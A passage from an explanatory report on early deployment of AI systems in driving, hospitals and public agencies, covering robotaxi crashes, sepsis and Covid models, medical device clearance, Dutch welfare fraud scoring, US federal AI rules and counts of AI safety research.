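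Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo's own braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy. Uber's engineers solved the radar and brake problems before testing resumed nine months after the crash, so doing this safety research first would have delayed the programme by months at most.

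The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The board called this a typical effect of supervising automation and blamed Uber for failing to prepare for it. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. In autumn 2017 the company had removed the second employee from each car, which let it run more cars. Managers had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, but they rarely checked the cameras that faced the operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers.

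The board also criticised Arizona's lack of oversight. The state suspended Uber's testing but did not change its requirements, so other companies could have kept testing the same way. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the safety assessments compulsory. By then, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had given 62 permission to test with a driver. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary, but since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes.

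Uber was therefore too early in testing on that road at that speed, at night and with one person in charge, but that doesn't mean it should have stayed off every road. When it resumed testing, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in the car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. It could have tested in Tempe under similar restrictions from the beginning.

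### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a better argument for expanding. In April 2023 it reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers would have had in similar conditions. On 10 August California's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The fire department had objected, listing 55 times that year when robotaxis had got in the way of its crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the motor vehicle department had Cruise halve its fleet.

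On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision and followed the standard procedure of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver might well have hit the pedestrian too, but would probably not have driven on with her under the car. Pulling over is normally a good fallback, but it fails if somebody is underneath. Cruise could have tested that case with a dummy on a closed track. The favourable collision rate over a million miles did not reveal this problem.

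Cruise's lawyers later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At the meeting, Cruise showed the video without mentioning the dragging, apparently hoping that the officials would notice it, but a poor internet connection may have interrupted the playback. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise recalled 950 cars, paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

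Supervised testing and a small driverless service were reasonable steps for Cruise, but the August 2023 expansion came too early. Cruise hadn't solved the problem the fire department described, and commissioners could have kept the fleet small until it did. Cruise's concealment did more damage than the crash, because limited early use is defensible only if the company reports its failures promptly and completely.

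### Waymo's record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009 and spent more than a decade on the road before opening a driverless service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. In the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and five colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and divided the crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises this work and an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

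The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were those involving no other vehicle. No type of crash was significantly more frequent. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were about 85% less frequent, but there were very few of them, so this estimate is much less precise.

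Waymo is hard to compare fairly with human drivers because it drives on particular streets and must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police. Kusano and colleagues used police records for passenger vehicles from the areas where Waymo operates. They left out motorways, where the driverless service didn't yet run, and gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. This correction favours Waymo, but even if every injury crash had been reported, the 80% reduction in the earlier study would still have been about 70%.

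Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage figures. The crashes come from reports that federal law requires, and Waymo publishes enough data for other researchers to repeat the calculation. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims, and their results give some support. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, they found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Against drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come from comparing new cars with old ones.

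The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Human drivers have had 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, a distance in which average drivers would have had two or three fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have a 6% to 11% chance of covering that distance without one. RAND, a research institute, estimated in 2016 that proving the cars' safety in terms of deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles. It is also debatable which deaths should count. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

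The evidence doesn't support the claim that Waymo started too early in the cities and on the roads covered by these studies. Keeping its cars off the road until 2026 would probably have led to more injuries. The results don't automatically apply to snow, motorways or new cities, because each changes the conditions in which the cars operate, and they don't cover other companies' software.

### The school buses of Austin

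American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past such buses 19 times, once while a child was crossing. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were using the buses, but Waymo refused.

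According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo replied that no collision had occurred, that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses every week, and that they are safer around them than human drivers are. Waymo also praised the district for reducing violations by human drivers, which had been above 10,000 a year. These totals don't show which kind of driver breaks the rule more often, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people, but nobody has published how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus.

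In one violation, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. Its software asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Asking the assistant was a sensible safeguard, but it failed because the answer was wrong and nothing in the car overruled it, although the car's own cameras could have contradicted it.

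On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo should have accepted the district's request until it could demonstrate a working fix, even though it would have lost a few hours of business on school days.

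Robotaxis in a fleet share software, so they also share its flaws. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could run into chains and gates. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes how robotaxis froze and blocked other cars that December, when a power failure in San Francisco put the traffic lights out. Human drivers make more mistakes overall, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. But one good update can correct every car in a fleet, and there is no equivalent for human drivers.

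NHTSA is also investigating an accident on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by its own model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph before braking. A careful driver might have gone slower outside a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard in view. The agency is examining what speed was appropriate there.

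### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Within days, NHTSA asked the company for an explanation after passengers' videos appeared to show cars speeding and using the wrong lane. In October the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights and driven against traffic. The robotaxis use a version of that software, which owners have to supervise in their own cars.

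Tesla relies on cameras without lidar, which makes its cars cheaper. But glare or fog that defeats one camera is likely to affect the others, so evidence about how the cars perform in bad visibility is more important. In its 2025 crash reports to NHTSA, however, Tesla had the descriptions of what happened blacked out as confidential. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files such reports, but it compares the mix of crash types and can't show how often any company's cars crash.

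With an employee on board, Tesla's service was similar to the supervised tests that states had allowed since 2011, and just as defensible in principle. In January 2026 Tesla began to remove the employee from some cars. Unlike with Waymo, outsiders couldn't check whether Tesla was ready for that step. A company should have to give outsiders the evidence to check this before it carries the public without supervision.

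### What the law requires now

In April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a federal framework for automated vehicles, meant to protect safety, remove regulatory barriers and speed up commercial deployment. NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order and let American-built vehicles use a faster exemption route. Cars without pedals or a steering wheel need exemptions because they don't meet standards that assume a human driver. The law limits these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

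A House draft from early 2026 would have raised that limit to 90,000. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February, would let companies earn money from passengers and freight while testing, and would stop states from banning automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Congress had failed to pass earlier versions in 2017 and 2021. The main association of small truckers objects that driverless trucks could use public roads without independent safety verification, according to FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026).

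The bill would also require fewer crash reports. Companies would have to report deaths, injuries that send somebody to hospital, airbag deployments, towed vehicles, and collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They might no longer have to report a crash that left a passenger with a sore neck. Kusano and colleagues relied on reports of such minor injuries, so the bill could remove some of the best evidence that self-driving cars are safe.

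A separate highway bill is more careful about lorries. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, in a documented safety case, that an automated lorry is at least as safe as a human-driven one. A person would still have to be on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. A committee approved the bill by 62 to 2 in May. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes that committee vote, despite its title. In July the bill was still waiting for a vote by the full House (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026).

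Britain passed its law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before the cars arrived. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, however, ministers brought forward small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026. Companies need a permit for these pilots, and officials must consult the emergency services before granting one, whereas San Francisco's firefighters could only object.

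The British standard, a careful and competent driver, is stricter than the benchmark in Waymo's studies. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo with all drivers on the road, including those who were drunk, asleep or texting. A careful and competent driver has fewer crashes than the average for that group, but researchers don't yet have a good estimate of how many fewer.

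## What happened when hospitals and public agencies adopted learning systems early?

When hospital software fails to flag a patient who is getting worse, often nobody notices, because the patient was already ill and doctors miss such cases too. This makes the failures harder to count than road crashes, which usually leave a report. Researchers find the software's failures by reviewing thousands of records, and they have done that for only a few of the systems in use.

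### Covid scans

Early in the Covid pandemic, when some countries lacked laboratory tests, researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose the disease from a chest X-ray or CT scan. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every such model that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant. They excluded 258 of these for poor documentation, examined the remaining 61 in detail, and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

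Some of the faults were basic. In 16 of the 61 papers, the examples of ordinary pneumonia were X-rays of children aged one to five, while the Covid patients were adults. A network can score well on such data by telling children apart from adults.

Other researchers merged collections of images from different sources, which let a network learn to recognize the source instead of the disease. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the X-rays. The network still identified an image's source with an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.92 and "diagnosed" Covid with an AUC of 0.68. For a diagnosis, AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

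Merging collections also caused leaks, where the same picture is in both the training data and the test data. Some public collections contained others, and people who combined them didn't always realise. One team claimed to have validated its model on outside data, but that data included pictures the model had been trained on.

Only 13 of the 61 papers, including that one, reported a test on data from somewhere else. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a model can pass even a proper outside test without having learned anything about lungs, because the same shortcut may work in the outside data too.

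Poor documentation doesn't prove that a model is bad, and some of the papers that Roberts and colleagues excluded had appeared in leading journals. The review covers published research, not the models hospitals used, so it can't show harm to patients. It does show how urgency affected the research. Roberts and colleagues blame the emergency for much of the biased data, but researchers could have caught the worst mistake by reading the description of the children's X-rays.

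### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

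Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these cases. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them, or about one in eight. In most of those 843 cases, doctors gave antibiotics on time anyway. The alert could have made a difference in the other 183, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, attributes the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset, not to a calculation error. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it had partly learned to spot patients whom doctors were already treating. This raises measured accuracy but is of little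 use on a ward. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a reported success rate of 87% fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, a problem known as distribution shift, or the alerts may have been accurate but more than an overstretched staff could handle.

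Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and it performs better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the alarm threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

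That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, so each hospital has to test the model on its own patients. All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own records, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts prevent deaths.

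The first outside test of the new version across several health systems appeared about four years after the release. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were already using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the old one four years after the Michigan study.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors to develop a better sepsis alarm, called TREWS. In a study at several hospitals, patients whose alerts got a quick response died less often than patients whose alerts didn't. The study didn't assign quick responses at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result.

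### Clearance without a clinical trial

Epic's model reached hospitals without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI products that count as medical devices need clearance, but getting it rarely requires a clinical trial. Under the usual route, known as 510(k), a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older product may have been cleared the same way. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

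*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

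Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. That is plausible, but publicly traded companies also tend to be large and to sell complicated machines, and the study can't separate these explanations. The figures measure detected faults rather than harm to patients, since a recall often means a software correction.

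The link between missing studies and recalls looks weaker in newer work. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. They also recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of software-only devices. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the hardware effect remained strong, while the estimated effect of missing information about clinical studies was small and might be zero.

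Lee and colleagues propose requiring a trial before clearance, or letting clearance lapse if the company doesn't produce evidence. This is still reasonable, because a recall database only shows faults that somebody noticed, and nobody has a reason to recall a product that makes no difference to patients.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in Sweden ran a trial called MASAI to test whether AI could safely replace some of that work. The software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the image. The researchers randomly assigned women to this method or to the usual two readers.

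The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

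| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher than the usual rate. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. The 12% reduction reported in headlines is a difference of 11 women and could easily be due to chance.

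The extra cancers found at screening also need careful interpretation, because two randomly assigned groups of this size should have about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers and prevented at most 11 interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up, which would make finding them early a benefit. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those would harm the women. Later screening rounds should help show which group is larger.

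The trial took four years and nine months from enrolling the first woman in April 2021 to reporting the main result. Recruitment lasted 20 months, and each woman then needed two years of follow-up, which more money would not have shortened. Half the women in the trial had AI-supported screening in the meantime, and the first safety results, in 2023, also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. A health service short of radiologists could have begun a cautious roll-out then.

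The MASAI trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants hospitals to use tested tools and keep monitoring them.

### Easier entry for decision-support software

In the United States, software that reads mammograms still needs FDA clearance, but the rules are looser for software that works from a patient's records. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some of this software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation,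 so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Congress had a sensible reason for this, since a program that reminds a doctor of a published guideline doesn't need the same scrutiny as a pacemaker. But a busy doctor can't easily review the basis of a score that a learning system calculates from dozens of measurements.

In 2022 the FDA said that software offering a single recommendation, without alternatives, was a device. The agency removed that statement on 6 January 2026, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It made the change without asking for public comment first. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

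Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA softened its stance on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote. They had a point about the law, but the FDA has relaxed its rules for software that works from patient records, the kind that failed at Michigan.

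### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to try an AI product. In December 2025, Doctronic began a pilot there in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The system can't start new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to renew prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene.

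The case for Utah's pilot is that people fall ill when they run out of medicine. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also mentions the shortage of doctors and the cost of an appointment. Doctronic claims that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their drugs as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting a prescription. That share includes people who can't afford the medicine, whom faster renewals won't help.

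In the pilot's first phase, a clinician approves every renewal. In the second, the company checks 10% of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor disagreed, it was because they wanted more information first, though a second doctor usually thought that unnecessary. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the AI had been too cautious in about a third of them.

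These are decent results for a first phase, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctors might not have known about it. The state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit, since most measures of it come in later phases.

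Utah's medical licensing board learned of the state's AI prescribing pilot only after it had begun, and asked for its suspension in April 2026. The state refused, and later set up a joint working group with the board. Michelle Mello of Stanford worries that once people have accepted a system, its maker can change it a great deal without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October three more companies had pilots and two large health systems had signed on.

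Starting with a doctor on every case is the right design. The risk is in moving to the second phase. Before making that move, Utah should publish the error rate that would stop it.

### Two Dutch cities

Rotterdam began using a learning system in 2017 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex and command of Dutch. Investigators can question recipients about their bank statements and living arrangements, and recipients can lose their benefits as a result.

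Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and tested it on invented people, changing one detail at a time. They reported in 2023 that women scored as riskier than otherwise identical men, and that having children or speaking poor Dutch also raised the score.

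Caseworkers had picked some of the people in the training data, so the model may have learned to predict whom they suspected instead of who had broken the rules. A higher score wouldn't be unfair in itself if it reflected a real difference in rule-breaking, but Rotterdam used the model for about four years without establishing whether it did.

Amsterdam wanted to avoid the same mistake. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications. It used only 15 pieces of information, excluding sex and nationality, and was built so that staff could see how each piece affected the score. The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged people from different groups at similar rates. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background too often. Engineers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the difference between groups mostly disappeared in tests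 on past cases.

Amsterdam then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those who should be flagged. The city dropped it that November, after spending about half a million euros.

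Amsterdam's laboratory tests were far better than Rotterdam's, but their results were still wrong because past investigations differed from the applications that arrived in 2023. Half a million euros was a modest price for discovering the error in a pilot, before the model screened everyone who applied.

The comparison isn't perfect, since one city screened applicants and the other screened people already on benefits. Dropping Smart Check also returned the work to caseworkers, who have biases of their own. The council that represents Amsterdam's benefit recipients had objected to the whole project because, in its view, even a fairer system would still treat poor people as suspects, a problem that no fairness test could resolve.

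### The American government's own rules

US federal agencies also use learning systems to make decisions about people. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memo M-24-10, which gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced that memo on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, whose title begins with "Accelerating Federal Use of AI".

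The new memo has one category, "high-impact AI", for uses where the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Such effects include those on civil rights, health, critical infrastructure, and access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government benefits. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including many in medicine and policing, but an agency can decide in writing that a particular system doesn't qualify. The memo doesn't cover national security systems.

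For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects its real use
- write an impact assessment, which somebody who didn't build the system reviews
- monitor it for failures and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to fail safely
- give people who are affected a way to appeal
- consult users and the public

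This is a good list of requirements, and Rotterdam could not have met it. But a fraud model that only suggests whom to investigate might fall outside the definition, since an agency could say that the principal basis for stopping someone's benefits is the investigator's findings, not the score.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, 16 months after the deadline in the old memo. The safeguards are mostly the same. The main ones removed are the explicit duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Agencies must still consider civil rights in the impact assessment, so they can check for bias, but the memo no longer requires them to.

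An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must state in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must also tell the budget office within 30 days, review the waiver every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and applies the safeguards where practicable. The same officer must promote AI in the agency, much like the Pentagon under secretary who oversees testing and runs the board that removes barriers.

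Agencies publish annual lists of their AI uses. They reported more than 2,000 for 2024 and classed roughly one in six as affecting rights or safety. Many of these got extra time to comply with the old memo. GAO counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies that year, up from 571 in 2023, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Many of them are office tasks such as summarising documents. The lists can show that an agency says it has tested a system, but outsiders need the test results to judge the testing.

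### Is adoption too slow for a rush?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI is spreading quickly where mistakes can cause serious harm. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish progress in AI methods from their adoption by organisations. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but before using it, a hospital has to change how its staff work and decide who is liable. Similarly, factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity.

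Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest in safety-critical work. Most of the tools they examined, which predict people's behaviour for courts, insurers and welfare offices, were simple statistical models of a decades-old kind. They also discuss a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

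Some evidence suggests that AI is deployed slowly in high-stakes domains, which may leave time to do the safety research first. Researchers published hundreds of Covid models, but none were ready for use with patients. Waymo needed more than a decade to open its service to the public, and in Utah a doctor was still approving every AI prescription renewal seven months after the program began.

The sepsis model is harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although they use it as an example of why caution is needed. It reached hundreds of hospitals within about three years because they already had Epic's record software and only needed to switch the model on. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals were using predictive models, and that most of those got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals using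 predictive models, only 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

The essay measures the speed of adoption against the calendar and the size of the economy. For safety, it is better to compare adoption with the evidence that a system works, because individual organisations can adopt systems before they have that evidence even when adoption is slow on average. Rotterdam's model was a tiny part of the Dutch economy, but for four years it helped decide whom the city would investigate before anybody had shown that it was fair.

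Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI won't transform hospitals and welfare offices quickly, and their argument counts against emergency measures that assume it will. But it doesn't show that the systems already in use were tested enough. They also cite regulation as one reason adoption is slow in risky work. Since then, the FDA has stopped enforcing some rules and Utah has waived others, so adoption may not stay as slow as they described in 2025.

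## Has safety research kept up with deployment?

Five safety engineers at McMaster University in Canada suspected that engineers were putting machine learning systems into dangerous machines faster than anyone was studying whether the systems were safe there. They tried to test this by counting papers (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021, *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*).

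They went through six years (2015 to 2020) of 16 conferences and journals on safety, software engineering and machine learning. They looked for titles that contained both a machine learning term and a word such as "safety" or "risk", and added a few relevant papers they already knew. They sorted the resulting 140 papers by purpose:

| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 |
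| Studying the safety of systems that contain learning | 36 |
| Using learning as a tool to analyse safety | 74 |

The rows add up to more than 140 because some papers had two purposes. The first and second numbers were almost equal, although the team had expected the first to be much larger.

Askarpour and colleagues thought this result was too favorable, because their search would miss papers that didn't have "safety" in the title, as a paper on a pedestrian detector might not. They added two vehicle conferences, the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium and the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, and searched these for machine learning terms alone. This search revealed the gap, as in six years the first conference had no papers on the safety of learned components and the second had only a couple.

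The vehicle result is worrying, but the team changed the search words as well as the field. Searching titles for "safety" favors safety studies, so the broader search used for vehicles might have revealed a gap in the other 16 venues too. The sample is also small, and a count of papers doesn't measure deployment, since one company can put one design into a million cars. Safety papers increased in 2020, and Askarpour and colleagues concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before then. The survey is decent evidence that vehicle researchers neglected safety in the late 2010s, but it doesn't show whether safety research in general was keeping up with deployment.

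### Counting papers and money

Newer counts use software to sort far more papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, built a classifier using articles its staff had labelled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles in English from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but safety made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field grew too.

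*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes much faster growth. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not counting NeurIPS, one of the three conferences).

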